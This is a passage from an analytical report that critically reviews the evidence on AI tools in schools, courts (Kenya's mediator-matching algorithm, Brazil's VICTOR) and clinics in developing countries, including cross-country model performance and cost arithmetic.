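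The World Bank therefore proposes safeguards, including tutors that give hints, teachers who supervise their use, lessons that show pupils how to ask for explanations, and changes to the curriculum and exams. It cites two 2026 studies in which such guidance raised exam scores. These measures are sensible in a classroom, but a school that buys a safe tutor still can't control the chatbot on a pupil's phone, which will write the whole assignment. Supervised practice and exams on paper would probably do more to address that problem than any setting in the school's own software.

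The Bank also thinks governments in poorer countries can learn from others' mistakes, because AI is spreading more slowly there. But they may have little time to do so. In the Chinese county, where output per person is below $6,000 a year, the share of pupils using AI rose from almost none to about 80 percent in less than three years.

### Help for teachers and applicants

AI that helps teachers avoids much of this danger because pupils still do their own work, and it can also help pupils who have no device. The evidence is thinner, though, and some of it covers only whether teachers like the tool. Björkegren and colleagues (2025) studied an AI assistant that teachers in Sierra Leone used through WhatsApp. According to the World Bank, the teachers preferred it to searching the web because its answers were more accurate and relevant and used less mobile data. Using less data helps where data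 is expensive, but these findings don't show that the teachers' pupils learned more.

*Teacher Professional Development on WhatsApp and LLMs* (Cannanure et al., 2026) describes a trial of a training chatbot with 14 teachers in Cameroon. Some used it heavily, and one sent 238 messages. A trial this small can reveal practical problems, but it can't show whether the training improves lessons. One of the researchers advises the startup that helped run the trial, and another is affiliated with the startup.

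The study of essay marking in Brazil by Ferman and colleagues (2021) is more informative because it measured the effect on pupils' results. Software that predated ChatGPT graded practice essays and wrote feedback on them. Teachers used the time this saved to discuss structure, argument and clarity with their pupils, who then did better on a major college entrance exam. Researchers have since developed a smaller version for Brazilian schools without reliable internet access.

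Relieving teachers of marking helps only if they spend the time saved on teaching, as they did in Brazil. It also has a drawback if pupils no longer write the essays themselves, because nobody learns anything from feedback on an essay that a chatbot wrote.

The World Bank gives the example of ConsiliumBots, which offers college applicants in Chile personalized advice as they fill in their applications. A small mistake, such as listing only programs that are too selective for them, can leave applicants without a place. The Bank, citing Larroucau and colleagues (2025), says the tool helped 44 percent more students go to college and increased placement into higher-ranked programs by 20 percent.

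Those figures are relative, so their importance depends on the starting point. If 10 percent of a group would have gone to college without advice, a 44 percent increase means 14.4 percent went. If half would have gone, it means 72 percent did. The Bank doesn't give the starting point or say which applicants the figure covers. Advice can fill seats that would otherwise stay empty, but in a program that is already full, an applicant who gets in because of advice takes someone else's place. Advice that works very well in a trial could therefore help less once every applicant has it.

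Applicants' use of AI can also make them harder to judge. Awuah and colleagues (2025) studied applications for a teaching fellowship in Ghana a few months after ChatGPT appeared. Detection software flagged at least one essay as AI-written for 60 percent of applicants, though the true share is uncertain because such software makes mistakes. The teachers who graded the essays gave higher marks to better writing, but the difference was smaller when they suspected AI. Applicants who write well without help may therefore get less credit for it.

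## AI systems at work in the courts

Researchers have tested AI in courts far less than in clinics and schools. The background papers for the World Bank's report include reviews of education technology and of AI for frontline health workers, but none of AI for courts. The Bank's main example is software that recommends mediators for court cases in Kenya. In the one randomized trial with results, mediators with better records settled about as many cases as the others. The Bank bases its expected increase in settlements on a computer simulation.

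### Kenya's mediators

In court-annexed mediation, a court sends a civil dispute, such as an inheritance quarrel, to a neutral mediator before any trial. Kenyan mediators have 70 days to help the parties agree. If they do, the case ends and nobody can appeal; otherwise it goes back to a judge. Kenya first piloted mediation in family cases in 2016, and it now runs in 120 court registries across all 47 counties, according to The Star's *Judiciary pushes mediation to ease case backlog in courts* (2026).

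Getting a mediator could take longer than the mediation. The World Bank (2017) described a commercial dispute that went to mediation in early November 2016. The parties were late with their paperwork and with choosing a mediator, and they didn't have one until late February. They then settled in two sessions over three days.

Even without such delays, court officers took up to 10 days to find a mediator by phoning around and searching through spreadsheets. They now use a digital platform called Cadaster. According to Chapter 5 of the World Bank's report, it manages more than 10,000 cases a year and more than 1,500 mediators, and most cases get a mediator within a day.

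Much of the gain in speed probably came from putting the records in one place. In *A Justice System's Leap from Records to Results*, a set of slides from the World Bank's team, Lu reports that the share of cases with data problems fell from 73 to 2 percent between 2021 and 2022. The delay between referring a case and assigning a mediator shrank by about 60 percent. Lu lists these as immediate benefits of the platform, separate from the algorithm that came later. They are before-and-after figures, so other changes may have contributed.

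The argument that AI can stretch scarce experts doesn't fit Kenyan mediation very well. Accredited mediators rose from 74 in 2016 to 1,515 in 2025, according to the Strathmore Dispute Resolution Centre's *AI-Assisted Mediation*. The mediation office prefers that nobody handle more than three cases at once. Even if every case took the full 70 days, 1,500 mediators could handle more than twice the current number:

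1,500 × 3 × (365 ÷ 70) ≈ 23,500 cases a year

Lu found that some eligible mediators had many cases while others had none, though some courts and types of dispute may still have too few mediators. The more serious shortage is of good mediators. *Mediator Value Added and the Matching of Mediators to Court Cases* (Deeb, 2023) reports that 58 percent of mediations failed and that success varied greatly from one mediator to the next.

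### How the algorithm picks a mediator

Researchers at the World Bank, Virginia Tech and University College London designed an algorithm called SMaRT to make better use of the good ones. Farabi, Marti Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *SMaRT*, describe what it does when a case arrives:

1. It lists the mediators accredited for that type of dispute at that court.
2. It estimates from past cases how much each mediator raises or lowers the chance of a settlement. The estimate takes account of the type of dispute, the court, the period and how the case came to mediation, so that mediators don't look bad merely because they got hard cases. For mediators with few cases, it stays close to the average.
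3. In one version, it then draws a value at random from the range that each mediator's record makes plausible. The range is wide for newcomers, so some of them draw a high value and get a chance to prove themselves.
4. It simulates other cases that may arrive soon. A strong mediator who works at several courts may be worth keeping free for one where the alternatives are poor.
5. It weighs the expected settlements against a penalty for giving anyone more than three cases. The penalty rises with the square of the excess.
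6. It recommends one mediator.

A court officer accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the mediator must agree to take the case. The result is then used to update the estimate of that mediator's skill. The algorithm does not use mediators' personal characteristics, which Farabi and colleagues found did not predict skill. They also consider it discriminatory to assign cases on that basis.

An invented example shows how the penalty works. A family dispute has a 45 percent chance of settling with an average mediator. Amina raises that chance by 10 percentage points, to 55 percent, and Brian raises it by 4, to 49 percent. Brian is free, but Amina already has three cases, which is the limit. If the penalty for her first extra case is 1 point, her score is 54 and she still gets the dispute. The total penalty grows with the square of the number of extra cases, so the second adds 3 points, the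 third 5 and the fourth 7. For similar disputes, Amina would score 50 on the third extra case, still above Brian's 49, and 48 on the fourth, which would go to him. She could end up with six cases, twice the limit. If the penalty for the first extra case were 10 points, Brian would get the original dispute instead.

Now suppose Amina is away and the choice is between Brian and Carol, who has just been accredited. Carol's estimate is zero, but the range around it is wide. Farabi and colleagues put the standard deviation of mediators' skill at about 13 percentage points, so there is a nearly 40% chance that Carol's skill is above Brian's estimate of 4 points. If she settles the case, her estimate goes up.

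### Expected and measured results

The World Bank writes in the overview of its report that the algorithm made assignments fairer and "increased the chances of successful mediation". In Chapter 5, it writes only that the algorithm should raise resolution rates by up to 8 percent over time. The study behind that figure supports the Chapter 5 claim, with large qualifications, but not the claim in the overview.

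Farabi and colleagues had so far tested SMaRT only in simulations, which used the records of 30,633 Kenyan cases from 2016 to 2025 to imitate how cases arrive and how much mediators differ. In the table, overload increases by one for each day that a mediator is one case over the limit. Inequality ranges from zero, if every mediator gets the same number of cases, to nearly 100 percent, if one mediator gets them all.

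| What the software starts with | Rule for assigning cases | Cases settled | Overload per mediator per year | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information on skill | Least busy mediator | 46.7% | 0.1 | 26% |
| True skill | Best available mediator | 56.9% | 0.3 | 75% |
| True skill | SMaRT, light penalty | 61.7% | 52.7 | 87% |
| True skill | SMaRT, heavy penalty | 57.4% | 0.9 | 75% |
| Past results | Best available mediator | 47.3% | 0.4 | 63% |
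| Past results | Best available, with random draws | 48.9% | 0.3 | 51% |
| Past results | SMaRT with random draws, light penalty | 49.5% | 9.3 | 52% |
| Past results | SMaRT with random draws, heavy penalty | 48.9% | 0.3 | 47% |

The 8 percent is almost certainly the step from 56.9 to 61.7 percent:

61.7 ÷ 56.9 ≈ 1.08

To achieve the gain, the software had to have from the start a measure of every mediator's true skill, which no court can observe. It also had to give the best mediators very heavy caseloads. When the software was heavily penalized for overloading mediators, nearly all of the gain disappeared.

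The lower half of the table is closer to what Kenya can expect. In those rows, SMaRT settled at most 49.5 percent of cases. A much simpler rule, which also makes random draws but does not plan ahead, settled 48.9 percent. Most of the benefit therefore comes from tracking mediators' results and giving cases to mediators with short records. A version of SMaRT without random draws settled as few as 44.8 percent, less than simply choosing the least busy mediator, because it kept assigning cases to experienced mediators and missed better ones with short records.

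None of these comparisons includes the old system, in which officers chose mediators by hand. Farabi and colleagues say that this led to barely more settlements than taking mediators in turn would have. If choosing the least busy mediator is a fair stand-in for taking them in turn, SMaRT might raise settlements from 46.7 to 49.5 percent, or about 280 more a year out of 10,000 cases. That is a relative gain of 6 percent, which makes the World Bank's "up to 8 percent" plausible, but the 6 percent is a rough guess from two separate simulations.

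The claim of fairness is also uncertain. In the simulations, caseloads were always more unequal with SMaRT than when the least busy mediator got each case. The parties may benefit because they get better mediators, but weaker mediators are left with little work. SMaRT could still be fairer than the officers, who often passed over mediators with good records, but Farabi and colleagues didn't simulate the officers' choices.

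The one trial with results used a simpler version of the software. Deeb registered a plan to randomly assign at least 300 cases between October 2023 and February 2024, half to mediators with better past records and half to the others. Lu reports that settlement rates were similar in the two groups, though the mediators with better records closed their cases 15 percent faster.

This is awkward for SMaRT, which uses past settlements to predict future ones. If the records measured skill perfectly, and mediators differ as much as Farabi and colleagues estimate, the two groups' settlement rates should have differed by about 21 percentage points. The records are much less reliable than that, since a mediator needed only four past cases to have an estimate. The trial was also small, and with 300 cases it would more likely than not have missed a difference of 10 points. It therefore doesn't refute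 the method, but it provides no evidence that mediation has become more successful. Lu's slides nevertheless put the possible increase in settlements at 10 to 20 percent. The finding on speed also needs confirmation, because Deeb's public registration lists settlement as the main outcome and no others.

A year-long randomized trial of SMaRT now has ethics approval. Lu explains that the trial will compare the algorithm with a simple, fair rule inside the same software, since going back to choosing by hand would be impractical. This is a good test of the algorithm, but it won't measure what Kenya gained by replacing the spreadsheets. The World Bank calls the algorithm "newly deployed", while Farabi and colleagues describe it as waiting to go into Cadaster. Neither reports results from its use.

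More settlements would not necessarily mean fairer outcomes. A mediator who presses a widow to accept a poor share of an inheritance gets the same credit as one who finds a fair solution, and the widow can't appeal. The trial could check by asking the parties some months later whether the agreement had held and whether they thought it was fair.

Kenya's courts have had clearer success with a much simpler tool, a one-page sheet listing the main reasons for adjournments in each court, which algorithms had identified. *Data Science for Justice* (Chemin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a nationwide randomized trial in which some courts gave the sheet only to judges and others also gave it to committees of court users. The sheets prevented about 20,000 adjournments. In another draft, Chemin and colleagues report that information combined with accountability made cases 22 percent shorter, and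 that workers in the regions concerned were more likely to have formal contracts. A court with decent records could try this before buying any AI.

### VICTOR in Brazil

Brazil's courts had 82.7 million pending cases in March 2024, which helps explain their interest in software. The Supreme Court started VICTOR, a project with the University of Brasília, in late 2017. The court accepts certain appeals only if they raise a constitutional question that matters beyond the parties, and it sorts them by topic so that similar appeals get the same answer. VICTOR turns scanned pages into text, picks out the main documents and suggests a topic for each appeal.

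People often say that VICTOR does in five seconds a sorting task that takes staff 40 minutes. The claim goes back to Dias Toffoli, then president of Brazil's Supreme Court, who made it publicly in 2018, when the project was about a year old. For the master's dissertation *O Sistema Victor e a abertura institucional do Supremo Tribunal Federal*, Coelho (2025) asked the court how long VICTOR takes to match an appeal to a topic. The court gave no figure, but replied that a suggested topic appears as soon as the appeal enters its digital system.

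The court told Coelho that VICTOR was fully deployed by June 2025. It put accuracy at around 90 percent for the most common topics and gave no figure for the rest. The software stops making suggestions for rare topics, so it helps least with unusual appeals. The court publishes no regular report on how well VICTOR works. Coelho concludes that VICTOR has made the court considerably more efficient, but concedes that few numbers support this.

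The five-second figure, even if accurate, covers only the computer's part of the work. An analyst still has to check each suggestion. If that takes 10 minutes, VICTOR saves 30 minutes per appeal, which is valuable but much less dramatic. Hurrying the check would be risky because one suggestion in ten is wrong. Coelho warns that an error could lead the court to admit one appeal and reject another that raises the same question.

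### Transcripts, translations and drafts

Some of the most useful court software may be the kind that does simple tasks such as translation and transcription. India's Supreme Court has used AI to translate judgments since 2019 and to transcribe some of its hearings since 2023. In the state of Kerala, the High Court told trial courts to start recording witness testimony with Adalat AI, a transcription tool, in November 2025. A judge who doesn't have to write testimony by hand or dictate it to a typist could hear more witnesses in a day. The High Court could have tested whether cases then end sooner by first introducing the tool in a random selection of courts.

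Translation matters in a country where the highest court works in English and most people don't speak it well. Someone who knows the law also needs to check the translations. In one case, the software translated "leave granted", meaning the court has given permission to appeal, into Hindi as an approved holiday. A Hindi-speaking lawyer would easily notice that mistake, but might not notice a missing "not".

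Drafting tools come closer to the judge's own work. In December 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court introduced MARIA, a generative AI system that helps write summaries and reports. Coelho notes that Brazilian critics worry more about systems like MARIA than about VICTOR. A wrong topic is a single item that an analyst can check, but a draft contains many small choices about which facts to mention and how to describe them, and a judge who edits it may never learn what it left out.

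There is little experimental evidence on how judges use such help. In one of the few randomized trials with a working judge, Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) tested a simple risk score in Dane County, Wisconsin. They randomly chose the cases in which the judge received the score, which predicted whether a defendant would miss a court date or commit another crime if released. The score made little difference overall to the judge's decisions. The doctors who assessed Kenya's medical alerts similarly complained that clinicians often failed to act on good advice. But this result is a poor guide to how a judge would use a fluent draft, which may be much easier to accept than to ignore.

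### What a court may not leave to AI

In January 2023, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, quoted ChatGPT in a ruling in favor of an autistic child whose family could not afford the fees for treatment. Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in judgment T-323 of 2024. It found no violation of due process, because the judge had reached the decision independently of the chatbot. But it held that AI cannot replace a human judge in weighing evidence, interpreting the law or deciding a case. Judges may use AI for support if they disclose its use, check its output and protect personal data.

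A rule like this allows Cadaster or a transcription tool, but it limits how far AI can make up for a shortage of judges, since the central task still takes a judge's time. It is also hard to enforce, because an overworked judge can sign an AI-written draft after a quick glance, and the ruling will look the same as one that took a day of thought.

Invented citations are one of the few signs of such shortcuts. Language models sometimes make up court decisions with convincing names and dates. In 2023, the body that oversees Brazil's courts opened an inquiry into a federal judge whose ruling cited nonexistent precedents generated by ChatGPT. In South Africa, a High Court judge found in January 2025 that only two of the nine cases cited by one side's lawyers were real. Today's models make such mistakes less often, especially when they can search a database of actual judgments. But where no complete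 database exists, the model has less to draw on, and the other side will find it harder to prove that a case is fictitious.

AI can also produce false evidence. In *Strengthening the Kenyan Court-Annexed Mediation Against the Threat of Deepfakes*, Okochil argues that mediation is especially vulnerable because it is informal and has no rules of evidence. A mediator, unlike a judge, has no power to rule that a recording is fake. A party who settles because of a forged document may discover the forgery only after the agreement is final.

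Accountability for automated decisions is a problem throughout government, but courts have a particular duty to give reasons that people can challenge. In Kenya, the parties are fairly well protected against a bad choice of mediator, because they can refuse to settle and take the case to a judge. The software poses a greater risk to mediators. According to an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register their trials, Cadaster's data will also guide decisions about accreditation. A mediator with a low estimate could lose work because of a few unlucky cases, and should at least be able to see the estimate and dispute the records it is based on.

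Brazil has had national rules on AI in the courts since 2020, and Silveira, Ribeiro and Freitas assess VICTOR against them in *An Analysis of the Normative and Constitutional Adequacy of the Victor Project*. The Supreme Court told Coelho that it stores VICTOR's suggestions and could open the code for an audit if its leadership ordered one. It sees no need for a public account of the system's performance, because VICTOR only makes suggestions and staff check them. Coelho objects that staff can make mistakes too, and that sometimes only the people whose appeal is at stake would notice. They can't challenge a wrong suggestion unless the court tells them what it was.

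## Tests of how tools perform in a new country

Researchers designed Kenya's mediation software and Brazil's VICTOR for the courts that use them. Most of the AI tools a health ministry can buy come from other countries, and the World Bank warns that they may work badly in a new setting. The evidence supports the warning, though not for every tool. A British COVID-19 model was close to useless at two Vietnamese hospitals, but software that screens for diabetic eye disease was about as accurate in southern India as in earlier tests.

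### Why a model can fail in another country

An AI model learns whatever patterns predict the right answer in its training data, and some of those patterns hold only where the data came from. Patients' ages, diets and other illnesses differ between countries, so the same blood test result can mean different things.

Equipment differs too. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* describes eye software trained on photographs that experts took with fixed hospital cameras, after drops had widened the patients' pupils. In India, field workers going from house to house photographed more than 11,000 people with diabetes, using a handheld camera and no drops. The software flagged only 63 percent of the eyes that needed a specialist, and 70 percent of the eyes it flagged didn't need one.

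Differences in professional norms are harder to notice. *An LLM's Medical Testing Recommendations in a Nigerian Clinic* (McPeak, Sautmann and colleagues, 2024) examines the tool that the World Bank says recommended far too many laboratory tests because it had learned the medical habits of rich countries. The Bank's overview doesn't specify how many tests would be too many. Each test might have been reasonable in a hospital with its own laboratory and insured patients, but in a clinic where patients pay for tests themselves, the same advice could use up the money for their medicine. If American doctors judged the accuracy of the advice, they might not notice any problem.

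### False alarms where few people are ill

Disease rates matter even if a tool is exactly as accurate in the new country as in the old one. Suppose a program screens 10,000 people for tuberculosis and 1 percent of them have it. The tool has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 70 percent:

100 × 0.90 = 90 true alarms

9,900 × 0.30 = 2,970 false alarms

One in 34 people flagged is ill. If 10 percent of those screened had tuberculosis, the same tool would raise 900 true alarms and 2,700 false ones, so one in four of the people flagged would be ill. A developer that tests its product on hospital patients will therefore see far fewer false alarms per case than a program that screens whole villages.

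This matters for Cough Against TB, the phone app that listens to coughs. The World Bank considers it accurate enough to show who needs a confirmatory test, but reports its sensitivity and not its specificity. The Bank's only source is a web page by Wadhwani AI, the Indian organization that built the app with the government's tuberculosis program.

A ministry can't tell whether the app would save or waste laboratory tests until an independent team has evaluated it. The team would need to record coughs in ordinary clinics, give everyone a laboratory test whatever the app's result, and publish both measures. It should also repeat the study in any new country, where people may have different phones, noisier waiting rooms and other reasons to cough.

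### A British COVID-19 model in Vietnam

Yang, Dung and colleagues (2024) trained a model on patients in Oxford to estimate from blood tests and vital signs whether a patient has COVID-19. In *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, they tested it at four British hospital groups and two Vietnamese hospitals.

Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The British model scored between 0.76 and 0.82 in Britain, 0.58 in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.52 in Hanoi.

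In Ho Chi Minh City, the model flagged 91 percent of the patients with COVID-19 but cleared only 14 percent of those without it. Three-quarters of the patients there had the disease, so for every 1,000 patients, the model would have cleared about 104, including 69 with COVID-19. A doctor who relied on it to decide who could safely share a ward would have been wrong about two-thirds of the patients it cleared.

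The World Bank blames differences between the British and Vietnamese populations. These probably contributed, but so did differences between the hospitals. Both Vietnamese hospitals treat only infectious diseases and took the most severe COVID-19 cases, whereas only 4 to 12 percent of the British patients had COVID-19. Many of the Vietnamese patients without COVID-19 presumably had another serious infection, which is harder to distinguish from COVID-19 than an injury is. The model might have had similar problems at an infectious disease hospital in London.

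The Vietnamese hospitals' database also lacked some of the measurements that the original model used, so the researchers had to test a reduced version, which was less accurate than the original even in Britain. Some values in the database were so extreme that they were probably errors. Yang and colleagues left them in because a tool used in practice would have to handle them.

Other COVID-19 models have done better abroad. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* reports how well several models predicted death or the need for intensive care in low- and middle-income countries. One scored 0.76, against 0.77 in an earlier study of middle- and high-income countries, and another scored 0.84, against 0.70. Every model's accuracy varied from country to country, but it was not always lower in the poorer ones. A ministry has to test each tool, because a country's income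 is a poor guide to how well a model will work there.

### Eye screening in Thailand and Tamil Nadu

Researchers tested Google's eye-screening software on stored photographs from Thailand's national screening program. According to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, the software caught 97 percent of the cases that needed a specialist, compared with 74 percent for the program's human graders, but raised slightly more false alarms.

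Then nurses began using it with patients. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics. The team visited regularly for eight months, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. In the World Bank's account of the study, the software rejected more than 20 percent of the nurses' photographs because of the lighting. Uploads that had taken seconds in the laboratory took more than a minute, and at one clinic the internet failed for two hours in a single day.

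The nurses improvised by reading the medical histories of patients whose photographs the software had rejected and sending home those who seemed unlikely to have the disease, since the nearest specialist was often far away. The earlier test could not have revealed any of this because it included only photographs that were clear enough to grade, which left out the patients who would later cause the most difficulty.

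Google's software has screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) checked it against specialists' grades for 4,537 patients from 45 sites. The software had a sensitivity of 97.0 percent and a specificity of 96.4 percent for severe disease. It underrated four severe cases, but still rated them serious enough for a referral.

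Yet the software rejected 20.9 percent of the photographs in Tamil Nadu, about the same share as in Thailand. Specialists couldn't grade 13.1 percent of them either. But staff in Tamil Nadu followed a different procedure. They took up to three photographs of each eye, used drops to widen the pupil if all of them failed, and referred anyone whose photographs were still unreadable. Referring these patients is safer than guessing from their medical history, but it requires enough specialists to see them. The software rated more than a third of the sampled photographs as unreadable or showing at least moderate disease, although only 3.7 percent of the readable ones showed severe disease. About half of the photographs it rated as severe did not show severe disease.

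The Indian result is strong, with some qualifications. Several of the researchers work for Google or Verily, its partner in the project. The researchers counted only photographs on which all three graders agreed, which may have removed some of the hardest cases. The developers had also trained the software partly on images from Indian hospitals, so its success supports adapting tools to a country as much as importing them.

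### Chest X-rays

Software that reads chest X-rays has a better record of independent testing than most medical AI. By 2025, according to the World Bank, several commercial products for tuberculosis had passed tests by the World Health Organization. Buyers can trust these test results more than a developer's own figures, because the developer doesn't choose the images.

Foreign software may also lose less accuracy on X-rays than on blood tests. *Classifying abnormalities in chest radiographs from Vietnam using deep learning* describes a model trained on Vietnamese X-rays that correctly sorted 84.2 percent of images into normal and abnormal. An earlier system trained on foreign X-rays was correct on 79.6 percent of Vietnamese images. The two teams used different test images, so even this small gap may not be real. When the researchers set the Vietnamese model to catch 90 percent of abnormal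 X-rays, its specificity was 71.9 percent, close to that of the imaginary tuberculosis tool with 2,970 false alarms.

Even after a product passes a test, a clinic has to decide where to set its threshold. The low threshold in the Blantyre trial led to many unnecessary laboratory tests. A program that buys an approved product should still try it on a few hundred local patients first.

### African and South Asian languages

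Language models learn mainly from text on the internet, and far more of it is in English than in any other language. Adelani and colleagues (2025), whom the World Bank cites, tested models on reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge in 16 African languages. Accuracy averaged about 45 percentage points lower than in English and French. The Bank adds that ChatGPT recognizes only 10 to 20 percent of sentences in Hausa, which 94 million Nigerians speak.

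These figures probably make today's models look worse than they are. Adelani's team finished its paper in January 2025, so even the newest models in it are nearly two years old. The average also includes weak models. The World Bank says in an endnote to the sentence about Hausa that the latest models are doing increasingly well in Mali's 13 official languages.

In the Rwandan test of health workers' questions, the performance gap between questions in Kinyarwanda and their professional English translations was much smaller. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low resource settings* suggests that accepting this loss may often be better than paying and waiting for a translation.

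Good results in a standard language may not carry over to everyday speech. In an Arabic experiment by Alshemali (2026), replacing a single key word in a formal sentence with its Egyptian equivalent cut one leading model's accuracy from 94 to about 65 percent. Mothers don't text a clinic in formal language, so a health service should test its chatbot on real messages, including misspelled ones.

The World Bank report's evidence on South Asia is more about bias than accuracy. Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) found that several language models from rich countries repeatedly linked good qualities with some groups in India and bad ones with others. A test of grammar or translation would miss this bias, which could do harm in a tool that summarizes court cases or job applications. Models can also lose some of the meaning of text in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, such as Hindi and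 Tamil, because they may break words into too many fragments.

### Ways to adapt a tool

The cheapest way to adapt a tool may not involve changing the model. In Thailand, better lighting would have solved part of the problem. With predictive AI, a clinic can also change the score at which the tool flags a patient, but that could not have fixed the British model in Hanoi, because its scores were barely better than chance.

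For a language model, the next cheapest step is to write better instructions. After the study of excessive testing in Nigeria, several of the same researchers wrote a prompt meant to produce short advice that relied less on laboratory tests. Their trial's registration, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, identifies the model as a September 2024 version of OpenAI's o1-mini. Abaluck and colleagues found in that trial that the advice led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have come back negative, but to add tests for urinary infection and anemia that would also have come back negative. A newer model might follow such instructions better, but it would need to be tested.

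Developers can also link a model to local documents, such as guidelines or regulations. When a user asks a question, the software finds the relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. The city of Buenos Aires did this with its WhatsApp chatbot, Boti, to help residents with more than 1,300 government procedures. This method suits facts that change often, because staff can replace a document without changing the model. But it helps little if the model can't interpret the question, and the model's answers will repeat any errors or outdated information in the documents.

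Further training on local data, often called fine-tuning, changes the model's own parameters. Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, compared three ways of moving a COVID-19 model between British hospitals: leaving it unchanged, adjusting the threshold and training it further. Further training worked best. The later study in Vietnam also compared it with building a new model from Vietnamese data alone:

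| AUROC of each model | Tested in Ho Chi Minh City | Tested in Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| British model, unchanged | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| British model, trained further in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| British model, trained further in Hanoi | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| New model, trained in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| New model, trained in Hanoi | 0.61 | 0.66 |

Local data helped in every case, even when it came from the other Vietnamese hospital. Starting from the British model gave a smaller and less certain advantage, and in one case the new model did slightly better. None of the adapted models matched the British results. So good local records were the scarce resource, and a hospital that keeps them on paper can't use either method.

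Small predictive models like these are fairly easy to build from scratch, but language models are not. A middle option between fine-tuning a language model and building a new one is to train an existing model on a very large new body of text. Nearly 200 people from more than 60 institutions in 15 countries used this method to build Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, from Meta's Llama 3. India went further and gave the company Sarvam AI access to more than 4,000 advanced chips for six months. In February 2026, Sarvam released two language models that it had trained entirely in India. The World Bank doesn't compare their accuracy in Indian languages with that of general models, so it is hard to judge what the extra effort achieved.

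### What accuracy tests can't show

An accuracy test compares a tool's answers with reference answers, which can be wrong. In Tamil Nadu, the reference was the opinion of American eye doctors looking at the same photographs. If disease lay outside the camera's field of view, the doctors and the software could both miss it, and their agreement would count as a correct answer. Accuracy can also change after the test, as clinics replace cameras or start seeing different patients. Brant and colleagues drew a new random sample about every three months, which is a good model for other programs.

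Even a correct result helps a patient only if someone acts on it, and trials of image-reading AI have seldom shown that it improves health. The software did well again in a later Thai study, but *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on that study, lists possible advantages that the study did not prove, such as more patients keeping their referrals because they get results immediately.

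Brant and colleagues estimate that the Tamil Nadu program has referred at least 22,200 people with severe disease since 2019. Without treatment, half of eyes at the most advanced stage go blind within five years, so the benefit could be large. But the researchers don't report how many of these people received treatment. If the people referred kept their appointments at the same rate as the Rwandan patients who got their results immediately, about 11,400 saw a specialist.

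The 22,200 referrals also cannot all be attributed to the software, because eye doctors examined every patient at the program's hospitals anyway and remotely reviewed cases from the smaller vision centers. The software probably made the most difference at the diabetes clinics, where patients had no full eye examination. Following a sample of the people flagged there would show how many reached a specialist and how many got treatment in time.

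## Studies of what the tools cost

The World Bank calls small AI "low-cost", and the software often is. Public clinics in India can have software read a chest X-ray for less than 40 cents. But software is usually a small part of what clinics and schools have to pay for, and whether it saves them money depends on what they would have done without it. That is why two studies of the same tuberculosis software, one in India and one in Nigeria, seem to reach opposite conclusions.

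### What the price of a model leaves out

In the Kenyan trial at Penda Health, the language model cost four cents per patient. A clinic that wanted the same service would also need computers, an internet connection, electronic records for the model to work from, and engineers to keep everything running. It would have to train its clinicians and probably coach them, as Penda did. In some countries, a regulator would have to approve the software first.

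Staff time can cost more than the model. In the first Penda study, AI made the typical visit 3.4 minutes longer. If a clinician costs three dollars an hour, the extra time costs 17 cents, four times the price of the model. AI did not lengthen visits in the later trial, so a clinic might avoid this cost, but it would need to measure visit times to know.

Follow-up care adds to the cost. In the Blantyre trial, finding each tuberculosis case took about 23 laboratory tests. A cartridge for that kind of test cost a Nigerian program $11.33 in 2022. At that price, the cartridges would have cost the clinic about $260 per case. Buying the cheapest software could therefore cost a program more overall if that software raises more false alarms.

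### Cost per user and cost of setting up

A rough formula covers most systems:

total cost = S + T × (M + N × c)

S is the cost of setting the system up, and T is the number of years it runs. M is the yearly upkeep that stays the same however many people use it. N is the number of users or cases a year, and c is the cost of each one. c is high in front-end AI because every user has to be equipped and trained, but in back-end AI it is often only the cost of a little computing.

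Suppose a ministry sets up two systems, each of which costs $300,000 to build and $100,000 a year to maintain. One is an assistant for 50,000 teachers that costs $20 a year per teacher. The other checks 50,000 tax returns a year, at ten cents each, and suggests which ones to audit.

| Cost over five years | Assistant for teachers | Audit software |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Upkeep | $500,000 | $500,000 |
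| Users or cases | $5,000,000 | $25,000 |
| Total | $5,800,000 | $825,000 |
| Total with twice as many users or cases | $10,800,000 | $850,000 |

The example also clears up an apparent contradiction in the World Bank's advice. In Chapter 5, the Bank says that set-up costs dominate in back-end AI, but in Chapter 8, which advises governments on using AI, it warns that "the dominant costs are ongoing, not up-front". Both can be true, depending on the comparison. The audit software costs little more when it handles more returns, but over five years its upkeep costs more than building it did, so a ministry that budgets only for the set-up will run out of money in the second year.

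Preparing the records accounts for much of the cost of setting up a back-end system, and AI is making that work cheaper. Bäcker-Peral, Meursault and Severen (2026), whom the World Bank cites, found that using AI to turn large historical tables into usable data cost one-fiftieth as much as outsourcing the work. The share of tables with structural errors also fell, from 61.4 to 0.35 percent. Court files with handwritten notes and missing pages will probably be harder to convert.

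Rori, the mathematics tutor in Ghana, shows how little a front-end tool can cost, at roughly five dollars per pupil. The World Bank doesn't break that figure down, but it can't include a phone for each pupil, because a $60 phone that lasts three years costs $20 a year. If 20 pupils share the phone, it adds only one dollar each. The five-dollar figure is therefore plausible for a school that already has phones or can share them, has a mobile signal, and has an adult free to supervise. A school without these would pay more for the same lessons.

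### Tuberculosis software in India and Nigeria

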